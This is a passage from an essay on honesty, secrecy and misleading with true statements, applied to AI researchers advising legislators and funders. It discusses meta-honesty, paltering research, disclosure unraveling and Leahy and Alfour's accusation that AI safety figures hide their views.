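Yudkowsky may overstate his case when he says that consistent refusal across ordinary life fails even in principle. Suppose someone has something to hide about one evening in 10,000, and refuses to discuss that evening and a random 1% of the others. When he refuses, the probability that he is hiding something is only about 1%. A friend would probably ignore that. A policeman might not, because the probability has risen a hundredfold and searching a house takes him little effort. Occasional random refusals could therefore protect ordinary privacy fairly well, but they don't protect a fugitive in the attic.

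*Consistent Glomarization should be feasible* (2020) also disputes the claim, and suggests answers built around the word "or". Yudkowsky's essay gives an example. Asked whether he would lie about having robbed a bank, he replies that either he did rob one and thinks it acceptable to lie about it, or else his answer is the one that follows. The reply is true in both cases. The only obstacle to talking like this every day is that other people would find it unbearable, which supports the practical half of Yudkowsky's argument.

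Another forum post, *Privacy, Honesty, Imperfect Glomarizing*, presents the problem as a choice of two from privacy, honesty and normal conversation. Anyone who wants normal conversations can't always refuse to confirm or deny, so they must give up some privacy or some honesty. Yudkowsky gives up a little honesty and tries to be open about how much.

### Meta-honesty

His rule, which he calls meta-honesty, is that a person should be at least as honest as an unusually honest person and, when asked, should give a frank and accurate picture of the circumstances in which she would lie.

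Suppose Yudkowsky tells a friend that he stayed at home last night. A friend who knows his code can conclude that he wasn't at the cinema, since he wouldn't lie about that, or on a secret date, since he would have said that he couldn't tell. The friend can't rule out that he was hiding a fugitive. Yudkowsky says that a lie to hide a fugitive would still be deception, because even a friend who has discussed the code at length won't remember every exception each time they talk.

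Questions about when someone would lie can easily become traps. A Gestapo officer might ask a householder whether he would lie about hiding Jews in order to find out whether he is hiding any. Yudkowsky therefore bans using such questions to extract facts. A person who suspects this is happening may say that the question is too specific, answer a more abstract version, or refuse to answer. Yudkowsky wants people to sometimes respond in these ways even when they have nothing to hide, so that the responses don't reveal anything. This is glomarizing again, and he thinks the topic is narrow enough for it to work. If someone clearly states that she "irrevocably" worries about the questioning and the questioner continues, she may lie to him. Otherwise, Yudkowsky considers lying about when one would lie an extremely serious breach.

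Yudkowsky says in capital letters that the rule does not allow a person to lie so long as she is honest about when she would. She has to be willing to defend each exception in public as a case where even an unusually honest person should lie. He also asks whether she would defend the lie to someone who had never heard of meta-honesty. A researcher who tells a legislator that she doesn't expect human-level AI before 2060, when she expects it by 2030, can't excuse herself by saying that she would have admitted to such lies if he had asked.

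Yudkowsky worried that people would misread the rule anyway. In a review of the essay, Ben Pace (2019) reports that he first thought it allowed people to lie as long as they were open about it, despite the capital letters. He and his friends needed several readings to understand it. Pace considers the idea valuable but too hard to serve as a shared norm, because people will learn the word without the details. He imagines someone accused of lying who calls himself meta-honest, then declines to discuss a similar case because the question is too specific, which looks to his accuser like more evasion. Such confusion is harmless in most discussions, but it can do real damage when one person is accusing another of dishonesty. Pace proposes that anyone asked to follow the code should be free to set the term aside and say in plain words what they are agreeing to.

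In the comments on the review, a reader objects that the code joins two separate ideas, since someone could be truthful about when he lies and still lie far too often. Pace answers that meta-honesty is a form of extreme honesty, so a habitual liar isn't practising it. Yudkowsky intended this, but the reader has found the weak point. The part about answering hypothetical questions is new and easy to remember, while the demand for unusual honesty sounds like a preamble. Someone who drops that demand is left with the permission to lie that Yudkowsky says he isn't giving.

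Yudkowsky admits that the code is only as reliable as a person's claim to be meta-honest. A stranger can't test that claim by asking about it, and no wording can fix this, so the code helps most among people who already have some reason to trust each other.

### What Conjecture's staff say when asked

Conjecture's secrecy policy explicitly includes meta-honesty. Employees should not volunteer that they are keeping a secret, but if asked directly, they should say that they follow a policy of hiding things and explain why. This duty to explain resembles the one the court imposed on the CIA, but Conjecture adopted it voluntarily.

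In the policy's example, a researcher from another organisation asks an employee at a conference what Conjecture is working on. The employee should describe the public projects, and may add that there are private and secret ones that staff don't discuss, "even if you are not part of any". If employees without secrets make the same remark, listeners can't use it to identify those who have them.

Some informal advice in the same document makes this harder. According to this advice, flat refusals are sometimes best, but it is usually easier and safer to talk about other work and avoid implying that there is anything hazardous to discuss. Staff who follow it will refuse outright only when they have no alternative, so their refusals will reveal more. They must also notice when changing the subject has become dodging a direct question, because the policy then requires them to admit that they are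 withholding something.

### "What do you want?" and "How likely is disaster?"

Conjecture's rule covers technical projects, but the researcher could adopt a similar one for her opinions. She would tell everyone that she never says whether she wants AI development stopped or how likely she thinks a catastrophe is. If she never made an exception, nobody could infer her views from a refusal.

But a perfect refusal leaves the listener's beliefs unchanged. A navy wants that when a foreign government asks about its submarines, but the legislator came to her because his own guess wasn't good enough. He needs to know her aims and her estimate of the risk, though not her training shortcut. If he would rely on her only after ruling out that she wants development stopped, her refusal will keep him from trusting her even if she doesn't want that.

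Refusing to confirm or deny gives people with popular views a reason to speak up, and their answers expose the rest. Suppose five honest advisers to a legislator put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%. He knows the five estimates but not who holds which, and he considers high numbers alarmist. If all five refuse to answer, he may assume that each holds the average view, about 21%. The three with lower estimates look better if they answer, so they do. He now assumes 45% for the other two, so the one who believes 30% has reason to answer as well. The last adviser can still refuse, but the legislator knows her estimate is 60%. Navies avoid this problem because one commander sets the rule for every ship. No one can give such an order to independent experts, and those with reassuring opinions have little reason to stay silent to protect colleagues with frightening ones.

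Refusal is easier to defend when the listener can check the advice without knowing the adviser's aims. If the legislator asks the researcher how much computing power a training run used, he can have someone else check the figure, whatever she wants for the future of AI. How much the listener depends on her also matters. Yudkowsky says that if he had robbed a bank during a temporary mental breakdown, he might conceal it from the public, but he would have to tell the people whose dealings with him depend on his being reliable. By the same reasoning, the researcher could refuse to discuss her aims with a stranger at a party and still owe the funder an answer.

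A refusal has one large advantage over a lie. The legislator knows that he hasn't had an answer, so he can ask somebody else or give the expert's advice less weight. He may not be grateful, though. Yudkowsky cites *The surprising costs of silence*, which reports seven experiments with 3,883 participants on lies told to help the listener. Speakers often judged it more ethical to leave something out than to tell such a lie, while listeners often thought the opposite. This suggests that an expert who refuses to answer may seem less honest to the legislator than she does to herself, but it doesn't show that legislators would like experts to lie to them about catastrophe.

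The court's demand in *Phillippi* suggests that refusals of this kind can be judged by asking the researcher for her reason, in as much detail as she can give without revealing the answer. She can easily explain that she won't discuss training methods because someone might use them. She would find it harder to explain why she won't give her estimate of the risk. She might be able to show that disclosing the number would do harm. But if she is withholding it because the legislator would trust her less, he has reason to want the answer.

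## True statements chosen to leave a false picture

The researcher may decide to answer the legislator and say nothing false. She can still mislead him by choosing which truths to tell, and simple arithmetic shows how far that choice can shift his beliefs.

Suppose she knows ten independent considerations that bear on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Five each double the odds, and the other five each halve them. The legislator starts with an estimate of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If she tells him all ten, the doublings and halvings cancel and he stays at 10%. If she tells him only the five reassuring ones, and he takes them as a fair sample of what she knows, he halves his odds five times and ends at about 0.35%. A campaigner with the opposite motive could tell him only the five alarming ones and raise his estimate to 78%.

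| Alarming considerations she adds to the five reassuring ones | His odds of catastrophe | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 4 | 1 to 18 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 1 to 36 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 1 to 72 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 1 to 144 | 0.7% |
| 0 | 1 to 288 | 0.35% |

Including one alarming point among five reassuring ones makes her look balanced and may make him less suspicious, but it leaves his estimate at 0.7%. Checking her facts wouldn't help him, because everything she said was true. Real considerations usually overlap, so a careful listener would change his estimate less than this to avoid counting the same evidence several times.

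The legislator may have only ten minutes, so she has to choose what to tell him, but a short answer doesn't have to mislead. If she has time for two considerations, giving him one alarming and one reassuring would leave his estimate at 10%, the same as hearing all ten.

### Reading silence as bad news

The legislator could protect himself by assuming that she left out whatever would hurt her case. If he knew she had ten considerations and he had heard five reassuring ones, he would suppose the other five were alarming. If he also assumed they were equally strong, he would return to 10%.

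Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, showed that sceptical buyers can defeat a seller in this way when he knows how good his product is and can keep quiet about it but can't lie. Economists call the result "unraveling". The last of the five advisers in the earlier example gave away her estimate in the same way, by refusing to answer.

In a simple game, a sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either reports it truthfully or says nothing. A receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for an accurate guess, while the sender earns more for a high one. If no sender ever reported, receivers would guess 3, the average. Senders with a 4 or a 5 do better by reporting, so they report. Silence now means 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so senders with a 3 report as well. Silence then means 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, so senders with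 a 2 also report. In the end, only a sender with a 1 has no reason to report, and receivers treat silence as a 1.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play this game in a laboratory. Senders reported favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they thought receivers would guess, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. So unraveling stopped early, and senders with low numbers gained by keeping quiet.

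The legislator is in a worse position than these receivers, who knew that a number existed and that the sender had seen it. He may not know that the researcher has any other considerations. He also can't learn which advisers leave things out by watching dozens of predictions about AI catastrophe come true or fail. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means, and the legislator needs the same help here.

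### How a hazard policy gives silence an excuse

Unraveling also fails when a speaker might have an innocent reason for silence. Ronald Dye showed this in a 1985 paper about company managers. If investors can't tell whether a manager has any news, a manager with bad news can keep quiet and look the same as one who has no news. The same reasoning applies when listeners know that someone has news but can't tell whether she is free to share it.

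In the number game, suppose that a random half of senders can't report their numbers. Receivers who hear nothing must then allow for the chance that the sender has a high number but can't report it. If the senders who can report do so only with a 3, 4 or 5, the average number among all silent senders is about 2.6. A sender who can report still gains by reporting a 3 but does better by keeping quiet about a 2, so the unraveling stops there.

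A policy of withholding hazardous findings can create this kind of uncertainty. Suppose the legislator asks the researcher whether her latest results make a catastrophe look more likely. There is a 30% chance that they do, and he knows that she hides bad news and reports good news whenever she can. If none of the good news is hazardous, her silence tells him with certainty that the news is bad. If half of it is hazardous, she has to withhold it in 35 cases out of 100, and she chooses to withhold bad news in another 30. Her silence then means bad news in 30 cases out of 65, or about 46%. (The calculation is the same as for refusals to confirm or deny.)

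| Share of good news that is too hazardous to report | Chance that silence means bad news |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 25% | 63% |
| 50% | 46% |
| All | 30% |

She gains this cover without breaking the policy or saying anything false about it. The policy may be good, and colleagues who sincerely want to prevent harm may have written it. But the more widely people accept it, the less they can infer from anyone's silence.

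This harms honest colleagues. Suppose another researcher reports good and bad news alike whenever it is safe to do so, and that good and bad news are equally likely to be dangerous to share. Her silence then gives the legislator no reason to change his estimate of 30%. But if he can't tell her from a colleague who hides bad news, he will suspect her more than she deserves.

The remedy is to make the excuse harder to use. Breit's committee read the fission papers itself, so an author couldn't decide alone that his paper was too dangerous to print. Conjecture's policy formally rules out embarrassment as a reason for secrecy, but outsiders still have to trust the company to classify its own secrets. The legislator can also ask her narrower questions, such as whether her results made her more worried. A hazard policy doesn't obviously excuse her from answering those.

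### What happens when people mislead with the truth

Unlike the senders in the number game, Mary misled John with a true remark about Valentino's illness. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2016) studied this tactic, known as paltering, in two pilot studies and six experiments on negotiation.

In the most realistic experiment, 80 students each negotiated face to face to sell land to a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth far more for shops and offices than for housing, and the students had instructions to ask whether the buyer planned commercial development. He always did, and depending on the condition, he admitted it, claimed he planned to build housing, or made remarks such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

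| Buyer's answer | Average lowest price the seller would accept | Sellers who thought he planned commercial use | Honesty rating (1 to 7) after sellers learned the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | $53.6 million | 92% | 6.0 |
| Misleading truth | $46.5 million | 8% | 3.0 |
| Lie | $45.2 million | 3% | 2.3 |

The misleading truth worked almost as well as the lie. Before the sellers learned what the buyer had planned, they trusted him about equally in all three conditions. Afterwards, their trust fell sharply if he had misled them, whether or not he had lied. The gap between the last two honesty ratings wasn't statistically significant, but with so few students the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. In a follow-up, 155 people read about a similar sale online and judged the misleading buyer about as unethical as the lying one.

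People who mislead others with true statements think they are more honest than their victims do. In another experiment, 98 pairs negotiated over similar land by online chat. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, but the sellers rated it at 2.8 once they knew the truth. Rogers and colleagues explain that speakers focus on whether their words were true, while listeners focus on having been misled. A researcher who gave the legislator five reassuring truths might likewise overestimate how readily he would forgive her.

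Paltering didn't clearly raise buyers' earnings, either. Among buyers in the chat experiment who reached a deal, those told to palter earned 16% more than those told to be honest. But 15% of the paltering group's negotiations ended without a deal, against 2% in the honest group, and counting those failures, the two groups earned almost the same. Of the buyers told to answer honestly, 20% paltered anyway. Some may have thought they were following the instructions.

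Paltering looks worse when it answers a direct question. In one experiment, 255 people imagined selling a car with engine trouble and answering a buyer with favorable facts about how smoothly it drove. They rated their own conduct at 2.7 out of 7 if the buyer had asked about the engine, and at 3.4 if he had asked only about dents. So an adviser who selects reassuring facts for a speech may feel fairly honest, but if a legislator asks her directly how likely she thinks a catastrophe is, giving the same facts becomes harder to defend.

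Rogers and colleagues also conclude that people would rather palter than lie. In a survey of 184 executives, 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, and 21% said the same of lying. In an experiment with 550 people imagining a car sale, 71% chose to mislead the buyer when the dishonest option was a palter, compared with 55% when it was a lie, even though the lie was more likely to sell the car. But each participant could choose only between the truth and one dishonest message, so none chose between a palter and a lie.

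The survey calls for some extra caution because Harvard later found that Francesca Gino, one of the five authors, had committed research misconduct in other work. She denies misconduct. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, which records who collected the data, three of her four co-authors reported that she helped collect data for the survey of executives but for none of the other studies, and the fourth didn't know. Todd Rogers has posted the survey data online. Gino isn't known to have collected data for the land negotiations, which matter most here.

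### Kind lies and kind omissions

Negotiators mislead for profit, but an adviser may leave something out to spare her listener distress. *The surprising costs of silence* (2018) reports seven experiments, which suggested that listeners can resent silence more than a kind lie. The experiments covered health, layoffs and economic games, and the participants included cancer specialists, cancer patients and members of the public. Speakers thought more about the harm deception would do to them, such as guilt at breaking a moral rule, while listeners thought more about whether it would help or harm them. An omission spares the speaker that guilt but may not help a listener who was hoping for an answer.

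Emma Levine, who studies honesty at the University of Chicago, discussed a medical example on the podcast Hidden Brain. A technician scans a patient's kidney, sees that something is wrong and says nothing. Levine thinks people forget what a listener may imagine during a silence. She suggests the technician could say that the kidney doesn't look as expected, but that a trusted physician will interpret the scan and explain the next steps. That would be true and probably frighten the patient less than silence.

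The results disturbed Yudkowsky. In *Meta-Honesty* he describes his long-standing rule of never saying anything literally false, which still lets him withhold the truth. If listeners feel just as hurt by an omission as by a lie, he writes, the rule may not benefit anyone else and may only let him feel ethical. The economist Robin Hanson drew a more radical conclusion: "Mention all relevant issues, even if you have to lie about them." Yudkowsky couldn't accept that in daily life, and it doesn't follow from the experiments. They show that an omission can hurt people, which can usually be remedied by telling them what was left out.

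Surveys about medicine give mixed evidence on whether people judge misleading someone with true statements less harshly than lying. In *Lay attitudes toward deception in medicine*, 41.5% of respondents thought it worse to give patients false information, 16% thought it worse to mislead them with true information, and 42.5% saw no moral difference. But when the same people considered particular cases, many accepted partial disclosure in some of them, and very few accepted outright lies. In *Italian onco-haematological patients' preferences in bad news communication*, most patients said that a doctor who leaves out part of the truth to spare a patient pain is lying, and most said that lying to patients isn't legitimate. A speaker therefore can't assume that her listener will see a clear difference between leaving out part of the truth and lying.

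None of this gives an adviser much excuse for soothing a legislator. Unlike a patient, who may want comfort for its own sake, a legislator wants an estimate he can use. Listeners in the seven experiments tended to judge deception by whether it helped or harmed them. A legislator who judges it the same way has good reason to resent a reassuring answer that leads him to write a bad law.

### Is misleading better than lying?

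People's reactions to a misleading truth don't settle whether it is less wrong than a lie. Philosophers who think it is less wrong often mention St Athanasius. His pursuers met him on a river and, failing to recognise him, asked where Athanasius was. He told them truthfully that Athanasius wasn't far away, and they hurried on.

In "Lying, Deceiving, or Falsely Implicating" (1997), Jonathan Adler defends a moral difference between lying and misleading. He argues that a lie deceives a listener who just believes what he hears, while a misleading truth deceives him only if he draws a further conclusion. A rational adult bears some responsibility for the conclusions he draws. The pursuers, for example, could have asked the man in the boat who he was.

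Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that misleading is generally no better than lying. In her example, George wants to kill Frieda, who has a severe peanut allergy, so he cooks her dinner in peanut oil. She asks whether he put any peanuts in the meal, and he truthfully says he didn't. It would be absurd to think him even slightly better than a murderer who lied. Saul thinks people confuse judging the act with judging the person. Taking trouble to avoid a lie may show that someone cares about honesty, which is to her credit, but it doesn't make her deception any better.

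A defender could reply that a small difference between lying and misleading is impossible to see next to a murder. That seems fair, so a case with a less shocking motive is more helpful. The researcher could lie to the legislator and say she puts the risk at 0.35%, or she could select five true considerations that lead him to the same number. If she has the same purpose either way and he writes the same law, it's hard to see what he gains from her choice of method. Adler's point about responsibility doesn't help her much, because the legislator came to her because he couldn't judge the matter alone. Even if he was careless, that wouldn't make her less guilty.

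The method does make a difference if he asks another question, such as "Do you know of anything that points the other way?" If she keeps to a rule against lying, she has to disclose something or visibly refuse, whereas a liar can lie again. The rule therefore lets a careful listener find out that he is missing something, which is the best reason to care whether someone who misleads would also lie.

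The protection is weaker than it sounds, because it only works if the listener notices that his question wasn't answered. In January 1998 the journalist Jim Lehrer asked President Bill Clinton about Monica Lewinsky, and Clinton said there "is not a sexual relationship". Lehrer then asked in the past tense, "You had no sexual relationship with this young woman?" Clinton said that this was accurate, but again answered in the present tense. The relationship had ended months earlier. Rogers and colleagues open their paper with this exchange. Lehrer was an experienced interviewer and asked the right question, but many viewers still came away with a false belief.

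### Deep honesty

Some people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, think that not lying isn't enough. They use the term "shallow honesty" for avoiding falsehoods but choosing which truths to tell in order to get a result, such as a vote or a grant. For example, a campaigner is being shallowly honest if she uses whichever true message makes audiences most worried about AI. To be deeply honest, she would have to explain why she is worried and let them decide what to do about it.

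A deeply honest speaker doesn't try to manage her listener's conclusions, but she doesn't have to tell everyone everything. A grocery cashier who asks how a customer is doing doesn't want the answer the customer would give a therapist. The speaker can also keep a secret from someone who would use it to do harm, and she can avoid a subject if she says she is doing so.

The first argument against selecting true statements to steer listeners is that they know things the speaker doesn't. If an employee tells her manager only what is going well and tries to fix the problems quietly, a manager who knows an easy solution never gets the chance to offer it. Similarly, a legislator who hears all ten of a researcher's considerations may know that one of the reassuring ones depends on a law his colleagues are about to repeal. If the researcher is steering him towards a number she chose in advance, she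 will miss that correction.

Another argument is that attempts to manage people fail without the speaker finding out. Capable listeners notice a sales pitch, and they have little reason to mention it, because the speaker might respond with a better pitch. She then loses the people she most wanted to convince while thinking her message is working.

The advocates also borrow the idea of the winner's curse from auctions, where the winner has probably overestimated what the prize is worth. Suppose the researcher compares ten possible messages that are equally good, and misjudges each one by a random amount. If her errors follow a bell curve, the message that looks best to her will look better than it is by about one and a half times her typical error. She will therefore expect a large benefit from choosing her words cleverly, even though the choice makes no difference.

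This last argument shows that she will be disappointed, but not that she should stop optimising, because the message that looks best is still no worse than the others on average. To conclude that she should stop, she also has to believe that optimising does harm she tends to overlook. The main candidate is the loss of the listener's trust, and there is some evidence for that. Jensen, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy*, found that people thought speakers more ethical, and trusted them more, if they were honest without first finding out how honesty would affect others. This preference weakened when people could be certain that finding out wouldn't lead to a harmful lie, so they probably disliked the risk of a lie more than the forethought.

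Critics of deep honesty point out that it can burden or hurt the listener. A boss who tells a subordinate he finds her attractive is being open, but he may also be harassing her. Someone who turns down a date because of the other person's facial scar does no good by volunteering the reason. Advocates mostly agree and say honesty should remain kind. But in these cases the listener hasn't asked and doesn't need to know, whereas the legislator did ask and has a law to write.

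He can also get a fair picture without learning anything dangerous. Suppose two of the researcher's five alarming considerations depend on methods she won't publish. If she gives him only the other eight, his estimate ends at 2.7%. If she adds that she is withholding two technical points, and that each roughly doubles the odds, he can return to 10% without knowing what they are. He has to take her word for the doublings, which he will do more readily if she hasn't been choosing what else to tell him in order to steer him.

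## Misstating aims, timelines and risk estimates

The legislator doesn't need the researcher's shortcut to write a good law, but he does need her risk estimate. Suppose he would support a costly licensing law if he thought the chance of catastrophe was above 10%, and oppose it otherwise. She believes the chance is 30%. If she tells him 5% to sound moderate, he will oppose a law he would have supported had he known her real estimate. A campaigner who believes 3% but says 20% to get him to act wrongs him just as much, because he then supports a law he would have opposed. In both cases, the speaker has made a decision for which the legislator will be held responsible.

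False timelines and aims do similar damage. If a researcher who privately expects human-level AI in 2030 tells a funder it won't arrive before 2060, he may pay for a doctoral programme whose first students graduate in 2032. If she expects it in 2045 but tells him 2028, he may cancel the same programme needlessly. Knowing a speaker's aims helps listeners judge the rest of her advice. If a legislator knows that an adviser wants AI development stopped, he can ask whether she recommends certain tests because they would make AI safer or because they would make it impractical to build.

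Misstatements also hurt people who tell the truth. If a legislator thinks campaigners usually double their risk estimates, he will halve them and treat an honest 30% as 15%. The honest researcher then has a reason to say 60%, which would confirm the legislator's suspicion. If the legislator thinks experts understate the risk, he will read a sincere 5% as a higher number.

### Leahy and Alfour's accusation

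In 2023 Anthropic and some safety researchers were promoting responsible scaling policies, under which a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and promises to hold back if its safeguards aren't good enough. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour accused many supporters of these policies of privately wanting something else. Leahy, who ran Conjecture, and Alfour wanted all progress towards AGI to stop.

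They had heard the same tactical reasoning from safety researchers, investors and politicians, and it went roughly like this:

1. Stopping would be best, but it isn't going to happen.
2. It therefore makes sense to push for something achievable.
3. Anyone who admits to wanting a halt steps outside the "Overton window", the range of views that people in politics treat as respectable, and loses the credibility needed to win the achievable policy.
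4. So it's better to choose one's words tactically, while avoiding outright lies.

Leahy and Alfour reject the last step. They write that hiding beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things, is lying", whatever the speaker intends. They also complain that this hurt their campaign, because people kept telling them that they were a minority and that most of the AI safety community thought companies could continue acceptably. Leahy and Alfour believed that many in that community privately put the chance of everyone dying above 10% unless progress stopped. They named Paul Christiano, whose organisation ARC had called its version of the policy a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing.

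Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views on the dangers of AI or the advantages of going slower. He often says that the risk would be lower if the world could agree to build AI later. He usually adds that this looks costly and politically difficult, so he expects such an agreement would require clearer evidence of danger. His opinion differs from Leahy and Alfour's, and he had apparently been stating it openly.

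Other readers denied holding the belief the post attributed to them. One put the chance of doom at about 35%, but thought that scaling policies could bring it below 5% if a regulator required them and companies carried them out well. He also doubted that a pause in training larger models would help much while chips and algorithms kept improving. Another said he would press a magic button that stopped progress towards AGI for 50 years, but saw no great need for everyone to announce such views. Leahy and Alfour's phrase "in a saner world" does not distinguish a wish from a policy. Someone could sincerely tell Leahy that she would stop AI if she had the button, and just as sincerely tell a senator that she opposes a moratorium.

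Outsiders can't check how common the concealment is, because the evidence consists mostly of private conversations. MIRI wrote in 2024 that many people at more diplomatic organisations agree with it in private but soften the message in public. Eli Tyre talked to people in AI policy while evaluating a grant, and reported in a comment on Leahy and Alfour's post that many of them say true things but leave out whatever would sound extreme. These reports make the pattern plausible, but Leahy, Alfour and MIRI all want a halt, and it suits them to believe that others secretly agree.

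In his follow-up, *On lies and liars*, Alfour warns that people who say different things to different audiences can convince each audience that it is the one hearing the truth. By that reasoning, he and Leahy should have been wary when people agreed with them in private, because someone who tells a campaigner over drinks that AI should stop may just be trying to be friendly.

### Whether hiding a belief is lying

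Many readers objected to the word "lying". One pointed out that he takes iron supplements once a week, and that if he doesn't mention this, people will predictably assume he doesn't take them, yet nobody would call him a liar. Leahy and Alfour can answer that they were writing about grave matters, where listeners need to know what experts think. This meets the objection, but it relies on a duty to speak rather than on the definition of lying.

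In *On lies and liars*, Alfour defines a lie as communicating "anti-information", which predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. He accepts that some lies are justified, such as lying to a murderer who is looking for your friend, and that the public has no right to know about people's private lives. He also says that people can lie by accident, as when an employee sincerely repeats her group's bad arguments.

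This is far from the standard definition of lying. Alfour's definition might help a listener decide whose statements to rely on, since a sincere source who is usually wrong is no more useful than a dishonest one. But the original post accused people of "lying for personal gain", which is a claim about their motives. A commenter objected that a person who seeks influence to protect everyone isn't seeking it for personal gain in the usual sense. It is unfair to define lying without reference to intentions and then blame people as though they had bad ones.

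A reader of Leahy and Alfour's post on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that "mislead" would have been a better word than "lie". He was right, but the distinction does little to excuse someone who speaks tactically. If she chooses her words so that a legislator will misjudge what she wants, she is still deceiving him, which may be no better than lying.

### Backing a second-best policy

The same reader made a more important objection, that politics would be nearly impossible if everyone had to demand their first choice. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour may campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. She isn't being dishonest unless she misreports her preference for $20 elsewhere. Similarly, a researcher can think that an ideal society would halt AI development and still campaign for testing rules.

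Suppose the researcher wants a halt but is asking the legislator to support a testing bill.

| What she tells him | Is it honest? |
|---|---|
| "I support this bill." | Yes, though incomplete |
| "I support this bill. I'd rather have a halt, but I don't think one can pass." | Yes |
| "I'd rather not discuss what I would want beyond this bill." | Yes, and he can see that something is missing |
| "This bill is the sensible middle ground. Only extremists want a halt." | No, since she implies that she doesn't want one |
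| "No, I don't want a halt." | No, this is a lie |

Leahy and Alfour's complaint is strongest in the fourth case, where she makes her own opinion less respectable to seem reasonable. This harms both the legislator and the colleagues who admit to wanting a halt. But the same words would be honest if she really considered a halt extreme, so nobody can tell from the phrase "middle ground" alone whether ARC was misleading people.

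It can be hard to tell whether an answer is a lie. Commenters on the post discussed a Senate hearing where Senator Peters asked about "apocalyptic" risks from AI. The first two witnesses played them down, and the third, Jason Matheny, said he didn't know. One commenter thought this came close to a lie if Matheny privately found such risks credible. Another thought he was answering a question about timing, because the senator had finished by asking how soon the challenges might arrive. A third thought he had avoided the question, which is hiding a belief rather than lying about it. None of them could show that he had misstated his beliefs, because they didn't know what he believed at the time.

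### The case for tactical misstatement

An honest estimate may leave a listener further from the speaker's real view than a false one would. Suppose a researcher thinks the risk is 30% and a legislator thinks it is 1%. If she tells him 30%, he may decide she is a crank and stay at 1%. If she falsely tells him 10%, he may believe her and end up closer to her real view.

She may also lose access, because companies and committees can stop inviting people who alarm them, and someone more complacent may take their place. One critic of Leahy and Alfour noted that campaigners benefit greatly from being able to say that the heads of leading AI companies acknowledge the danger, and those leaders have influence because they stayed in the industry. Finally, she may fear panic, since frightened people can write bad laws or give up on a problem they could have solved.

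These reasons are serious, but most of them support choosing which true things to say at least as well as they support lying. She can tell the legislator, "My own estimate is 30%. Many experts give lower numbers, and this bill would be worth passing even at 10%." He then knows what she thinks and can act on 10% without having to trust her. The company heads in the example gained attention by admitting a danger, so they are poor evidence that people must deny one to be heard. The risk of panic is a better reason to take care with a speech to millions than to mislead a legislator in his office, who has time to ask questions.

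A rough calculation can still favour lying. Suppose the researcher thinks a halt would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points and a testing law would cut it by 3. The other numbers below are her guesses.

| What she does | Chance of a testing law | Chance of a halt | Expected cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands a halt and nothing less | 0% | 2% | 0.4 points |
| Backs the law and denies wanting a halt | 50% | 0% | 1.5 points |
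| Does the same, with a one-in-five chance of exposure | 42% | 0% | 1.26 points |
| Backs the law and admits that she would prefer a halt | 40% | 1% | 1.4 points |

If she compares only the first two rows, lying looks almost four times as good as honesty. But people who reason this way often forget the last row, where she is honest and still compromises. It beats lying once there is a moderate chance that someone will expose her. (The table assumes that exposure would cut the law's chances to 10%.)

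The result depends on her guesses. If admitting her preference would lower the law's chances to 20% instead of 40%, honesty would be worth only 0.8 points and lying would be worth more. So the arithmetic can't rule out tactical misstatement, but it does show how much she would have to know to justify it. She is badly placed to find out, because if she lies, she never learns how the legislator would have reacted to the truth. She also benefits personally from concluding that she should protect her reputation, so she ought to be suspicious of that conclusion.

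Some of the harm from misstating one's beliefs appears too late to influence the decision to do so. One commenter imagined an AI disaster on the scale of the September 11 attacks, after which officials learn that their advisers had expected something like it but never said so. The advisers would lose their credibility when it mattered most. Leahy and Alfour add that junior staff copy their leaders, so a leader's evasions can become habitual throughout an organisation.

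Understating the risk can also fail to persuade people. Campaigners who think the danger is substantial sometimes argue that people should care about AI even if the chance of disaster is tiny, because the consequences would be huge. One reader of forum debates has noticed that this argument puts people off, because they hear many appeals based on tiny chances of enormous harm and have learned to ignore them.

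### When most experts agree and few say so

Suppose that 60 of 100 experts favour a halt but only 5 say so. A legislator who counts public statements will put support at 5%, and the 5 who speak will look like eccentrics even though most of their colleagues agree with them. Each of the other 55 can correctly say that their own silence makes little difference, but together they hide the fact that a majority favours a halt.

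If the other 55 stay silent, a careful legislator can notice that their views are missing. If the 40 opponents all speak, he has 45 opinions, 5 of which (11%) favour a halt, and he can work out that the true share among all 100 experts is between 5% and 60%. But if the 55 tell him that they oppose a halt, he has 100 answers, 5% of them in favour, and no sign that any views are missing.

People find it easier to speak up when others do too. Suppose each of the 55 who have stayed silent would speak once 20 others had. Only 5 people have spoken, so all 55 wait. If 15 of them agree to speak on the same day, the remaining 40 will follow, and the legislator will see 60% speaking up. Leahy and Alfour proposed something similar, in which ARC and the funder Open Philanthropy would issue a blunt statement that safety staff at AI companies, and then company leaders, could repeat. Alfour thinks people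 find it hard to admit the danger mainly because experts' real opinions aren't common knowledge. An opinion is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does.

The example assumes that 60 experts favour a halt. If only 10 do, a campaign urging everyone to "admit" it may push another 50 into exaggerating, and the legislator will see 60% support when the true figure is 10%. An anonymous survey avoids both problems, because nobody has to go first and nobody gains by pleasing friends. However, the legislator can't ask anonymous experts to explain their answers.

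### Secret methods and blunt opinions

MIRI had for years done secret research while stating its opinions openly. In May 2024 its communications team explained how it would try to persuade major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) worldwide. In case that took too long, it also asked companies and governments to prepare an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous work quickly if they later decided to.

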